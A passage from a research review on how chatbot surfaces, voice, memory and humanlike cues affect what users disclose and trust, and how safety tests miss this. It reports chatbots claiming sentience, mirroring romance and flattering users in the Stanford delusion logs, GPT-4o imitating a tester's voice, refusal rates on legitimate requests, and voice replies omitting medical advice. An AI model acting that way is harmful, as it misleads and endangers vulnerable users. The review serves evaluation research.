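Costa-Gomes and colleagues' data don't fully support their conclusion that people treat the phone as a confidant. The most common pairing on phones was health with searching for information, which could be as impersonal as a question about vitamin D. They also published only the ranks of topics, not their shares. A tester who wants to estimate p needs the shares, because health could rank first on phones with 8% of conversations or with 40%.

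Anthropic publishes usage shares. For its January *Economic Index* report, Anthropic (2026) had Claude classify a million claude.ai conversations and a million API traffic records, all sampled from one week in November 2025.

| Share of conversations or records | claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| For work | 46% | 74% |
| Task handed over with little back-and-forth | 32% | 64% |
| Computing and mathematical tasks | 36% | 52% |
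| Office and administrative tasks | 8% | 15% |
| Teaching and coursework tasks | 16% | 4% |

Personal matters accounted for 35% of conversations on claude.ai but at most 26% of API records, where work made up the rest. Part of the gap in back-and-forth comes from the method, because Anthropic cannot link API requests and so classifies each prompt and reply alone, even when they come from the middle of a long exchange. The gap in subject matter is harder to attribute to the method. Testers who send messages about self-harm through the API use the same connection as its customers, but most customers use it for work.

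Two products with the same brand name can also need different test prompts. According to *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), just over 2% of prompts to M365 Copilot Chat, Microsoft's workplace version of Copilot, are informal conversation or entertainment.

People also do the same task differently in different products. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) looked at sessions that produced a blog post or article. The median session took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Claude's chat and in Cowork, a product for longer tasks, but had one human prompt in Claude Code. Anthropic also rated how much each session left to Claude's judgement, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average. The gap was still 0.26 points among sessions that used a Sonnet model, so the choice of model does not explain all of it.

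What people ask also changes over time. Personal use made up around 35% of conversations in Claude's chat and Cowork on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, when people asked more medical questions and sought more emotional support. Requests for sleep advice peaked at about 5 a.m. Anthropic (2026) found in its March report that, over longer periods, coding has kept moving from claude.ai to the API while the uses of claude.ai have diversified. A prompt set drawn from last year's claude.ai conversations would therefore probably contain too much code.

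### Who chooses which surface

None of these comparisons tracks the same people as they switch between a laptop and a phone. Different people choose different surfaces, and one person may use a phone for some subjects and a laptop for others. The Copilot data would look the same whether phones made people more willing to ask about their health or people with health worries simply had a phone nearby.

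Differences between groups of users can easily look like changes in behaviour. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) finds that what people asked Bing Copilot shifted over time because new users differed from earlier ones. Individual users had not changed their habits in the same way.

A developer forecasting harm on an existing surface needs to know only what people send there, not why they send it. The reason matters when the developer adds a surface. Suppose a company gives a voice mode to programmers who have only typed to its model. If voice users elsewhere talk about their health because they are older or sicker, the programmers will probably keep asking about code. If speaking itself changes what people say, the programmers' inputs will change too. Researchers have to assign people to surfaces at random to separate these possibilities.

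### Amount, intimacy and honesty

Most such experiments measure self-disclosure, which varies in amount, intimacy and honesty. "I'm 34, I live in Leeds and I have two cats" discloses several facts, none of them intimate. "I drink every morning" discloses one intimate fact. If someone who drinks every morning writes "I drink now and then", the subject is still intimate but the statement is not honest.

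Psychologists have mostly studied how widely and how intimately people disclose, rather than how honestly. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* summarises social penetration theory as the view that relationships deepen as people disclose more widely and more intimately, with painful emotions such as fear in the deepest layer. Honesty is harder to study because the researcher needs another way of knowing the truth. It may matter most for a safety test, since a man who drinks every morning may say he drinks now and then, and a model can give him advice that is sound for what he said but wrong for him.

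### Why people might tell a machine more

*Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) combined 39 experiments from 1969 to 1994 that compared computer forms with paper forms or interviews. People disclosed more on the computer, by an average of 0.33 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 63% of people using the computer disclosed more than the average person in the comparison group.

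The advantage was 0.62 over face-to-face interviews and only 0.20 over paper. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from removing the interviewer, which paper also does. The advantage was larger for sensitive questions (0.35) than for others (0.16), as one would expect if people fear being judged.

The results varied widely between experiments, and the average fell to 0.21 when Weisband and Kiesler removed six outliers. The effect also shrank over time, from 0.63 in studies published up to 1982 to a significantly lower figure in those from 1992 to 1994. Weisband and Kiesler suspected that people had grown used to computers and warier of them, but students, who presumably knew computers better, did not show a smaller effect than other adults. The 1996 figure is not a reliable estimate for a chatbot in 2026.

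A form on a screen differs from an interviewer in many ways. In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014) isolated one of them, the belief that somebody is listening. They recruited 239 people through Craigslist for a spoken health interview with an animated woman on a screen. They told some participants that software controlled her, and others that a colleague in another room was watching and controlling her. Whether software or a person actually controlled her did not depend on what participants had been told.

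Participants who believed that software controlled the interviewer reported less fear of being judged than those who did not (16.5 against 18.6 on the questionnaire) and less effort to make a good impression (56.3 against 59.8). Neither score depended on who really controlled the interviewer. One participant who had heard about the observers said they would have "said a lot more stuff if they weren't there".

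The experiment has three weaknesses. Gratch and colleagues analysed only 154 of the 239 people, partly because they dropped everyone who did not believe the story, so the two groups were no longer strictly random. The second result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both scores describe how people felt afterwards rather than what they had told the interviewer. According to USC Today, a journal article on this research led by Lucas found that people were also more honest about their symptoms when they thought no human was observing.

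In an experiment by Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018), described in *Replika in the Metaverse*, 98 people used an online chat platform to confide in what they took to be either a chatbot or a person. Both groups gained similar emotional, relational and psychological benefits, and disclosing feelings helped more than disclosing facts. This is consistent with Gratch and colleagues, since people can find it easier to open up to a machine without feeling better afterwards than if they had told a person. With 98 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference.

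Perceived anonymity is a related explanation, and it matters for products with memory. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), participants talked on two days either to a chatbot that introduced itself as a companion that remembered past conversations or to one that was a stranger each time. When the first conversation was about feelings, people were more comfortable confiding in the stranger, which they found more anonymous and less judgemental. When it was about facts, the stranger had no such advantage, and people enjoyed the companion more. Memory may therefore make new users less willing to confide but encourage those who have already chatted about harmless things.

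People may also disclose more when a chatbot shares something personal first. *When AI chatbots understand emotions* cites research in which chatbots that volunteered personal information drew more disclosure and trust from users, partly because users saw them as more human. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* reports more mixed results, including a case where a chatbot's deep disclosures failed to create intimacy. A developer can turn chatbot self-disclosure on or off with a line in the system prompt, so users could disclose quite different things to two products built on the same model.

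### Experiments with typing, speech and memory

If people confide most in whatever feels least like a person, they should disclose more when typing to a chatbot than when speaking to it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of this so far. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. One group typed, another spoke to a neutral voice and a third spoke to a more expressive one. A language model then rated how much information, thought and feeling each person disclosed.

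People who typed disclosed more than people who spoke, even though they spent less time with the chatbot (4.4 minutes a day, against 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the expressive one). Fang and colleagues suggest that typing is more private, especially in public places. People disclosed more overall to the expressive voice than to the neutral one, but they didn't share more feelings. In text, the chatbot also disclosed about as much as the user, which fits the idea of reciprocity, though it is unclear which was matching the other.

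This part of the study was exploratory, and the two voices differed in their system prompts as well as their sound. The neutral voice was instructed to be more professional, which might have made participants less forthcoming. About 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before. Many also had a set topic for each day, so the researchers partly determined what they talked about.

Older experiments suggest the same. *From robots to chatbots* lists a counselling experiment in which people disclosed less when the chatbot had a visual interface cue, particularly if it had an introverted personality. Gratch and colleagues cite work by Vardoulakis in which patients who used an animated character over time gave increasingly flattering accounts of themselves, while patients who used a text system gave less flattering ones. None of this is strong evidence, but it counts against the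 common assumption that people always disclose more to a more human surface. Users of a real voice surface might well mention injuries less often than a developer expects, the reverse of the earlier invented example.

Repeated use seems to affect disclosure more reliably than the interface does. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had a memory of earlier sessions, another had a profile drawn from a questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user. The number of personal disclosures rose from day to day with all three, by about 0.16 per session with the version without user information and about 0.25 with the one that had a memory.

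The extra increase with memory is tentative. Akbulut and colleagues did not plan the comparison in advance, the difference between the two versions (an average of 3.3 disclosures per session against 3.0) narrowly missed statistical significance, and the version with memory also had instructions on how to personalise its replies. Participants' ratings of their own disclosure did not differ between versions, so if the effect of memory is real, people told the chatbot more without noticing, and a survey of users would miss it.

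By the end of the five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Heavy users may also make more small talk. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper to the four-week trial, reports that among participants who could choose their topics, small talk took up a larger share of conversations as usage rose.

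### Private chats that became public

People decide what to disclose partly by guessing who will read it, and they can guess wrong. In 2025, users of the Meta AI app published private chats through its Discover feed, where strangers could read them. The same year, search engines indexed ChatGPT conversations that people had shared.

In both cases, users had taken some step to share, so any misunderstanding was about who might see the conversation. A shared link looks like a way to show a conversation to a few chosen people. A user could understand that anyone with the link can open the page and still not expect it to appear in a stranger's search results. If the share screen didn't make that possibility clear, it misled users, even if everything on it was accurate.

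Posting to a feed is more obviously public, provided the user knows the feed exists. Someone who has only used an app for private chat could think a share button saves the conversation or sends it to a friend. But an embarrassing post is weak evidence of such a mistake, because a man who publishes a question about his rash may not care who knows.

Participants in the study by Gratch and colleagues formed a belief about the audience before they spoke, so that belief could change what they said. People who shared a chat, by contrast, had usually typed their secrets before they saw the sharing screen, so the screen could affect only who read them afterwards. In the formula, it therefore raises h, the harm that follows an exchange, without changing p. Users may become more guarded once they hear about such incidents, which would change p.

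### What a matching set of test prompts would contain

To make its tests match real inputs, a developer would need a separate set of prompts for each surface, with each kind of prompt appearing as often as it does in real use there. The set for a phone app would include many health questions, including some sent at weekends and before dawn. The developer would still need its collection of rare and dangerous cases, but would have to report the scores on those separately.

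Outsiders cannot access such logs, and the public substitutes have gaps. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) drew about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats that users had agreed to make public. About 67% had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting. People who know their chats will be published may also ask their most sensitive questions elsewhere.

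Test prompts should include personal facts in ordinary tasks, not only in conversations about distress. *Personally speaking* reports that people disclose personal information even to assistants built for practical tasks, and that conversations with these disclosures are wordier, less analytical and use "I" more often. A realistic prompt might ask for help with a cover letter and mention in passing that the writer left her last job after a breakdown. The prompts should also include later sessions, with whatever the product would have remembered by then, because people disclosed least on the first day of the five-day trial and a test with no history simulates only that first day.

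The hardest test inputs to write are those in which the user leaves out relevant information. Someone typing alone at home might mention that he bumped his head and takes blood thinners, but speaking aloud on a crowded train, he might mention only the bump. A model that answers the full message well may, given only the shorter one, tell him to rest and see how he feels tomorrow. The test set therefore needs both versions, and the grader should check whether the model asks what medicines he takes when he doesn't mention them.

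## When people treat a system as a social partner

Whether a chatbot feels like a tool or like company may affect what people tell it and whether they follow its advice. Researchers usually call this anthropomorphism, but the word can cover three different things: a social reflex such as thanking a machine, a belief that the machine has a mind, and an emotional attachment to it.

People may be polite to a system, believe it has experiences, or become attached to it, and each can occur without the other two. A driver thanks her satnav out of habit but knows it is a gadget and would replace it without regret. An engineer suspects that a chatbot has some faint form of experience, yet he gives it curt orders and feels nothing when he closes the window. A widower never says please to his companion app and never doubts that it is software, but he grieves when the company shuts it down.

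*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) distinguishes the belief that a model has experiences, such as emotions, from the belief that it is intelligent. For example, a man on blood thinners could follow a chatbot's bad advice because he overrates its reasoning, even if he doesn't think it feels anything.

### Politeness to computers

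The best-known theory of social reflexes towards machines is named after *Computers Are Social Actors*, the title of a talk by Nass (1992) and a paper by Nass, Steuer and Tauber (1994). According to the theory, people automatically apply social rules to computers, even when they know that computers have no feelings. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, explains the reasoning behind it. For most of human history only living creatures behaved socially, so the brain evolved to react to any social behaviour as if it came from a living creature. A few decades with computers is too little time for the brain to evolve a different reaction, so people should keep reacting this way however familiar computers become.

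People give kinder answers to "How did I do?" than to the same question from a third party, and the classic experiment tested whether they do this with computers. Each participant read 20 facts about American culture on a computer and took a 12-question test. The computer told everyone that they had eight answers right and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated it on adjectives such as "friendly" and "competent", either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. The average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other. The program had no face or voice and never called itself "I", so it gave people little reason to be polite. Nass reported the same pattern with computers that spoke.

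However, only about ten people took part in each condition. Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2022 with 132 people, following the original scripts, and the average rating was 5.7 on both computers. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a 2020 attempt with robots that also failed.

Heyselaar suggests that the original effect came from novelty. The first participants used computers daily, but mainly for email and word processing, and had rarely used one that commented on their work. Other researchers found social reactions to a talking navigation system in 2005 but none in 2003 to a text chatbot, a technology Heyselaar counts as no longer new. That classification is debatable. Neither politeness experiment varied how new the computer was, and the original result could also have been due to chance in a small sample.

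Heyselaar also suggests that participants in 2022 may have assumed the two computers shared data online, and so been polite on both. The ratings fit this quite well, since 5.7 is close to the polite group's 5.6 in the original study. But comparing Dutch participants with American students from three decades earlier can't settle the question.

The failed replication is weak evidence about chatbots because the tutoring program, unlike a chatbot, did not hold a conversation. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* describes a closer test, which repeated an earlier experiment on chatbots that write in a conversational, human-sounding style. The style still increased social presence, the sense of being with somebody, but the effects were generally smaller than in the original, as one would expect if novelty explained part of the original effects.

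Even when people respond socially to a program, they don't treat it quite as they treat a person. In an experiment by Schechtman, a computer gave scripted replies in a text chat. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to a program and others that they were talking to someone in the next room. Participants who thought they were talking to a person did much more to establish a relationship.

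### Names, faces and the word "I"

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries chat with GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. Everyone knew it was an AI. One version had a human name (Alex, in English), a human emoji instead of a robot one, a casual style, and replies that varied in speed and length. A second was warm and asked friendly follow-up questions. A third had both sets of features, and a fourth had neither.

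On a five-point scale from machine-like to humanlike, the version with the name and emoji scored 0.20 higher than the plain one, the warm version 0.18 higher and the version combining both 0.39 higher. Trust did not rise with these scores. In a game with real rewards, participants could entrust up to 100 points to the chatbot, and on average they gave the most humanlike version no more than the plain one. The sample was large enough to rule out more than a small difference. Participants did write more to the most humanlike version, perhaps partly because it also wrote more to them.

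Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust stayed flat because the chatbot's humanlike features did not make it seem more competent. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. Across more than 2,000 interactions, a model's competence predicted how much people trusted it, but not how human it seemed. However, warmth predicted both, which is harder to reconcile with the trust game result.

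The averages may also hide differences between countries. Brazilians reported more trust in the humanlike chatbot, while Japanese participants reported less trust in the version with the name and emoji. These results are tentative because there were only about 100 people per version in each country. If the differences are real, a company that tested a new persona only on Americans would miss them.

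The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the name, because the name came with an emoji, a casual style and uneven timing. The effect of the word "I" is easier to isolate. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 American adults click through 20 prepared questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone received the same answers, which began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

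The pronoun did not affect how human the system seemed or how trustworthy people found it overall. With "I", answers about medication seemed more accurate and less risky, but answers about careers seemed less accurate and riskier. *Humanizing Machines* (2025), a review of human-like design, cites Cohn and colleagues among others for the claim that "I" raises credibility and lowers perceived risk. In this experiment, that was true only for medication. The experiment also used just one pronoun before each answer, which is much less self-reference than a chatbot talking about itself for an hour.

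### Voice

In the same experiment, half the participants also heard a synthetic female voice read each answer aloud. The voice raised the system's score for humanness, though by less than one point on a scale that runs to 25. Listeners rated the answers more accurate, even though the words were identical. They did not find the system more trustworthy overall, and they were just as likely to say they would check its answers elsewhere.

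The accuracy result matters most for safety tests. A grader who reads transcripts would give the spoken and silent answers the same mark, but a user might believe a wrong answer more readily after hearing it. However, the experiment measured ratings rather than behaviour, and participants could not ask their own questions. Its results may not apply to longer spoken conversations, such as those in the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues.

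People who thought the system was more human also tended to trust it more, and the correlation was strong. This does not show that making a system more human makes people trust it, because the voice made the system seem more human without increasing overall trust. Someone who liked the system might also have rated it highly on both measures, and the humanness score included a rating of competence.

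*Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) later reanalysed data from 1,485 of the same participants. The voice had a similar effect in all four generations from Gen Z to the baby boomers, although Gen Z found the system less human and trusted it less. Because the reanalysis uses the same data, it does not independently confirm the effect. Cohn and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice. That experiment also tested the cues together rather than separately.

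### Delays, memory and unprompted messages

A chatbot can seem more human by answering more slowly. The review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) describes a study by Gnewuch and colleagues in which a chatbot waited longer before giving more complex replies. The delays made users see the chatbot as more human, feel more social presence and report more satisfaction. *Beyond Words* (2025) points out that people in such studies knew they were talking to a program, and cites other research in which variable response times made people more inclined to follow a chatbot's advice.

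A typing indicator, the row of dots that suggests somebody is writing, differs from a delay alone. Cohn and colleagues showed the dots to every participant for a second and a half before each answer, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the dots made the system seem more human.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the best experiment on memory, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and randomly gave some chatbots access to the person's earlier conversations. Memory made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues had tentatively found that people disclosed slightly more about themselves when the chatbot had memory.

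The evidence is weakest for unprompted messages, because none of these experiments varied them. A chatbot that writes first may plausibly seem more like a friend, particularly if it has a persona and appears among a person's messaging contacts. However, some unprompted messages, such as dentists' appointment reminders, rarely create attachment.

### Whether plain text is enough

The surface may matter less than these cues suggest if people bond with a chatbot through plain text, and a good deal of evidence supports this objection. In a separate study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries type to GPT-4o for about four minutes in a survey window. Although the model's instructions barred it from claiming human characteristics, 68% rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% placed it on the "conscious" side of a scale.

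The figure for consciousness probably overstates what people believed, because people who had never wondered whether a chatbot is conscious may still have ticked the box when the survey offered it. When the researchers asked an open question about what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% how well it understood their perspective and 22.5% its speed.

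Researchers can measure a model's wording without any interface. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) tested four models from 2024 for 14 human-like behaviours, such as expressing empathy or claiming to have a body. Another model played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each, and three models judged the replies. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half the cases first appeared after the opening turn, so a test that stopped after one reply would have missed those cases.

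The researchers then tested whether these behaviours affect how human a model seems to real people. They assigned 1,101 adults to chat for 10 to 20 minutes with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro whose system prompt called for either many human-like behaviours or few. On average, people rated the first version 4 out of 5 for humanness and the second 3.25. This confirms that wording alone changes how human a model seems. But the experiment compared two extremes, so it does not show that users would notice the smaller differences between ordinary models.

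Kirk and colleagues tested whether wording also creates attachment. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking, with five settings from cold and formal to very warm. The interface stayed the same. On scales of 0 to 100, people who used the relationship-seeking versions scored 6 points higher on sadness when conversations ended and 10 points higher on feeling understood. These users did not find the chatbot more helpful. Attachment peaked at moderate warmth.

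These gaps are between warm versions and unusually cold ones, so they are larger than a company would see if it made a typical chatbot a little warmer. The results also suggest that novelty doesn't explain everything. Over the month, the warm versions' lead in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points to 4, but sadness at parting grew.

The objection is therefore largely right about attachment, but the product still matters. Schimmelpfennig et al. and Ibrahim et al. both changed the model's manner through its system prompt, so two products can have identical plain text boxes even if only one instructs its model to act as a friend.

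### The Stanford chat logs

Severe cases show how far belief and attachment can go. In the Stanford-led study *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families linked to a chatbot. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. A language model labelled each message with any of 28 codes that applied, such as whether the chatbot claimed to be sentient. It agreed with the majority of human raters on 77.9% of a sample of 560 labels.

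All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and all expressed friendship or romantic interest. The chatbots implied or claimed sentience in 21.2% of their messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Some users devised rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot from one session to the next. One repeatedly pasted in a description of its personality. Even when a product has no memory feature, users may therefore carry information between sessions themselves.

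The chatbots were also sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages, by a broad definition that includes summarising what the user has just said. Good listeners also do this, and it accounted for 36.3% of chatbot messages.

Such a sample can't show how common these spirals are. Moore and colleagues recruited through a support group, press coverage and word of mouth, and kept only logs with signs of delusion. They also had no comparison group, and thousands of other people may have had equally affectionate conversations without coming to harm.

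The logs can't establish cause and effect either. Conversations continued more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people who already want a long conversation may be more likely to turn romantic. The study did not compare surfaces, so it can't show what effect a voice or a name had.

The logs do establish that these exchanges happen, because they record the messages themselves rather than users' memories of them. That is enough to justify testing for such exchanges. The logs also suggest testing longer interactions. Some users exchanged tens of thousands of messages over hundreds of conversations, while Ibrahim and colleagues stopped after five turns and Kirgis and colleagues ended their simulated delusion conversations after 20.

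### Which cues have causal evidence

| Cue | Effect on how human the system seems | Effect on trust or attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, relationship-seeking wording | Increases it | Increases attachment; no overall effect in the trust game |
| Voice added to text | Increases it slightly | Answers seem more accurate; overall trust unchanged |
| Delayed replies | Increase it | Some evidence that varied timing makes people likelier to follow advice |
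| Name and face | Increase it as part of a package | No overall effect as part of a package |
| "I" instead of "the system" | No effect found | Varies by subject |
| Memory | Not isolated | No effect found on appeal; tentative effect on disclosure |
| Typing indicator | Plausible | Plausible |
| Unprompted messages | Plausible | Plausible |

The evidence is strongest for the effect of wording, which developers can test by typing to a model, provided they include the product's system prompt and continue the conversation over multiple turns. They can't measure the effect of a voice by typing, because a voice changes the listener's judgement while the words stay the same.

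## Voice interfaces

A voice interface can change both the model's reply and how the listener judges it. A spoken message may give the model more or less information than a typed one, and companies have good reason to keep spoken answers short.

### Two ways to build a voice interface

The simpler design chains together a program that turns the user's speech into text, a language model that answers the text, and a program that reads the answer aloud. In the other design, a single model takes in and produces sound. ChatGPT offered both in late 2024. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Standard Voice Mode used the chain and Advanced Voice Mode used the single model.

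When a voice product transcribes speech for a language model, the model receives only the words. If a woman says "I'm fine" through tears, the model receives "I'm fine". It gets no sign of slurred speech, a long pause before an answer or a man shouting in the background. The transcript can also be wrong, and a small error can turn "I can't feel my arm" into "I can feel my arm". But the model is an ordinary text model, so a developer can learn a good deal by testing it on transcripts of real speech, with the voice product's system prompt in place.

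A single model that handles sound directly can, in principle, make use of crying or shouting. It can also respond quickly. GPT-4o, the model behind Advanced Voice Mode, answers speech in 0.32 seconds on average, which OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) compares to a person's response time in conversation. However, such a model can fail in ways that a text model can't. It might guess a speaker's background from their accent, identify a stranger by voice or imitate the user's voice.

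Long answers are a problem in both designs. A reader can skim 400 words, but a listener needs nearly three minutes to hear them at a normal speaking pace. A 40-word reply takes about 16 seconds, but it will leave out much of what a typed answer would contain.

### How OpenAI tested GPT-4o's voice

To test GPT-4o in speech, OpenAI converted its existing text safety tests to audio. Voice Engine, the company's speech synthesiser, read each prompt aloud, GPT-4o answered in speech, and a program scored a transcript of the answer. GPT-4o gave unsafe replies in 1% of the text tests and 0% of the audio tests. It refused legitimate requests in 11% of the text tests and 9% of the audio tests. OpenAI concluded that the refusal behaviour it had trained in text carried over to speech.

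That conclusion is sound for the inputs tested, which were text prompts read aloud by a machine with no background noise. OpenAI acknowledges that intonation, mood, noise and people talking over one another could change how the model behaves in real use. It checked accents by synthesising prompts in 27 voices from speakers in many countries and comparing the results with those from three of its own voices. The model's safety behaviour was consistent across the voices, and it performed only marginally worse on other tasks with the more varied set.

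The refusal tests also measure only whether the model turns down forbidden requests and accepts permitted ones, not whether it offers help that the user needs but hasn't asked for.

Scoring only a transcript misses faults in the sound. The GPT-4o system card includes a recording from testing in which the model bursts out "No!" and then, without being asked, continues in a voice similar to the tester's own. OpenAI describes such cases as rare. The transcript would contain only an odd sentence, but someone who heard a machine switch to their own voice might well be frightened. OpenAI responded by training the model on preset voices and adding a classifier that ends the conversation if the output doesn't match them. The classifier caught every meaningful deviation in the company's internal tests.

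More than 100 outside testers, who between them spoke 45 languages, also looked for problems with the model from March to June 2024. In the last of four rounds, 65 of them talked to it live through the voice mode in ChatGPT's iOS app. These conversations came close to testing the finished voice interface, but the refusal rates in the card come from tests with synthetic speech.

OpenAI's product had safety filters too, which checked transcripts of what the user and model said. Such a filter can catch a threatening sentence but will miss a harmless one said in a threatening way. The scores in the card describe a model from 2024, but the method's limits apply to any later model that a developer tests in the same way.

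### The same injury, spoken and typed

*Not the Same Protector* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests what models do for a user who may be hurt, whereas much of the other research on voice safety treats the user as an attacker who might use tone or storytelling to get forbidden content out of a model. The researchers wrote a story of about 120 words in which the speaker confronts somebody for using their perfume without permission, starts a physical fight, and ends up at the bottom of the stairs with a bump on the forehead and a scraped elbow. The speaker is crying and swearing, and doesn't say how bad the injuries are.

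The bump matters because, under British clinical guidance, non-medical advisers should encourage anyone with concerns after a head injury to seek medical advice immediately, however minor the injury. A good reply should therefore mention medical care even though the speaker never asks about it.

In July 2026, the researchers put the story to Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok. They typed it into each company's app, played recordings of it to the app's voice mode, and sent it through the API, using audio where the API accepted it. They collected 30 replies from each model in each setting (360 in all) and added no system prompt of their own. Two of the researchers then coded every reply for five kinds of protective response, including telling the user to get medical care and asking about the user's current safety or injuries, such as "are you with someone right now?"

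| Model | Medical advice: API | Medical advice: text app | Medical advice: voice app | Safety question: API | Safety question: text app | Safety question: voice app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 30 | 30 | 25 | 0 | 23 | 22 |
| Gemini | 30 | 30 | 25 | 0 | 28 | 8 |
| GPT | 30 | 30 | 21 | 0 | 4 | 15 |
| Grok | 30 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A developer who ran this test only by typing, or only through the API, would have found that all four models advised users to get medical care every time. In the voice apps, 39 of the 120 replies omitted this advice, including 20 of Grok's 30. The voice replies omitted sympathy less often, and Grok expressed it in all 30 of its replies, even those without the advice.

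Claude told every user to get medical care, both in the text app and through the API. It asked about safety in 23 of 30 replies in the text app, but in none through the API. The API results therefore predicted the text app's medical advice perfectly but its safety questions very badly. If a company built a voice product on the API, its users would get no safety question unless the company wrote an instruction for it.

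The drops in medical advice for Claude and Gemini, from 30 out of 30 to 25, are borderline individually. The 95% confidence interval for 25 out of 30 is 66% to 93%, which overlaps with the interval for 30 out of 30 (89% to 100%). If the two apps were equally likely to omit the advice, all five omissions would fall on the voice side about 2.6% of the time. It is much less likely that two models would both show this pattern by chance. The intervals for GPT (52% to 83%) and Grok (19% to 51%) lie entirely below the interval for 30 out of 30, so chance is a poor explanation for their results.

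The comparison between the API and the apps is weaker than it looks because the two mostly ran different models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered through the API and Gemini 3.5 Flash in the app. For GPT and Grok, the researchers used dedicated audio models through the API. Claude Sonnet 5 answered in all three settings, but Anthropic's API did not accept sound, so the model received a transcript with measurements of pitch, loudness, speed and pauses. This format may have made a distressed message look like material for analysis. A length limit also cut off eight of GPT's API replies, any of which might otherwise have ended with a safety question. The other 112 API replies ran to completion and contained no safety questions.

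Comparing the text and voice apps avoids most of these problems, since Lee and colleagues list the same model for both. But they collected GPT's app replies through a ChatGPT interface for carrying out tasks rather than the usual chat, so ordinary ChatGPT users might have received different answers.

The test also stopped after one reply, so it may have underrated voice interfaces. People take short turns when they speak, and a nurse on the phone may ask whether you blacked out before telling you where to get care. GPT asked more safety questions by voice than in text, so it might have given some of the missing advice in a later turn. This doesn't explain Grok's results, because Grok asked a safety question in only four of its voice replies.

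The coding was fairly generous in some of the paper's examples. A Claude voice reply counted as giving medical advice when it called the bump on the user's forehead concerning, and several typed replies counted when their advice depended on symptoms. Stricter coding could lower the scores in both apps. All the figures also come from one story in one language. If a user reported chest pain and had no quarrel to discuss, for example, the replies might mention doctors every time.

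### Whether the replies were simply too short

Three of the four models gave much shorter replies by voice than in text, so the obvious explanation for the missing advice is that it didn't fit. Lee and colleagues call this the budget account and contrast it with a policy account, in which a model leaves out the advice even when it has room.

| Model | API, median words | Text app, median words | Voice app, median words | Voice replies with medical advice | Voice replies without it |
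|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 276 | 217 | 76 | 85 | 48 |
| Gemini | 45 | 404 | 44 | 54 | 34 |
| GPT | 84 | 118 | 113 | 140 | 26 |
| Grok | 106 | 388 | 42 | 58 | 38 |

The researchers rely mainly on GPT, which left out the advice in nine voice replies even though its median voice reply was about as long as its median text reply. But its voice replies ranged from 16 to 231 words, and the nine without the advice had a median of 26 words. Its shortest text reply was 95 words. Most of the omissions therefore came in replies far shorter than any of its text replies, as the budget account would predict.

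Gemini provides better evidence against that account. Its API replies were all between 25 and 54 words long, and every one told the user to get medical care. One expressed sympathy, recommended medical attention and suggested calling the emergency services in 43 words. Gemini's voice replies without the advice had a median of 34 words, so most of them had room for it. The API and the app ran different versions of Gemini, so the comparison shows that 34 words is enough for the advice, but not that the voice app caused the omissions.

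For every model, voice-app replies that advised seeing a doctor were longer than those that did not. This could mean that keeping replies short leads models to omit the advice, but the advice itself also adds length, so the pattern would appear either way. Telling someone to see a doctor takes about five words. A short reply limits what a model can include, and the results suggest that the models often included sympathy or a summary of the story instead of this advice.

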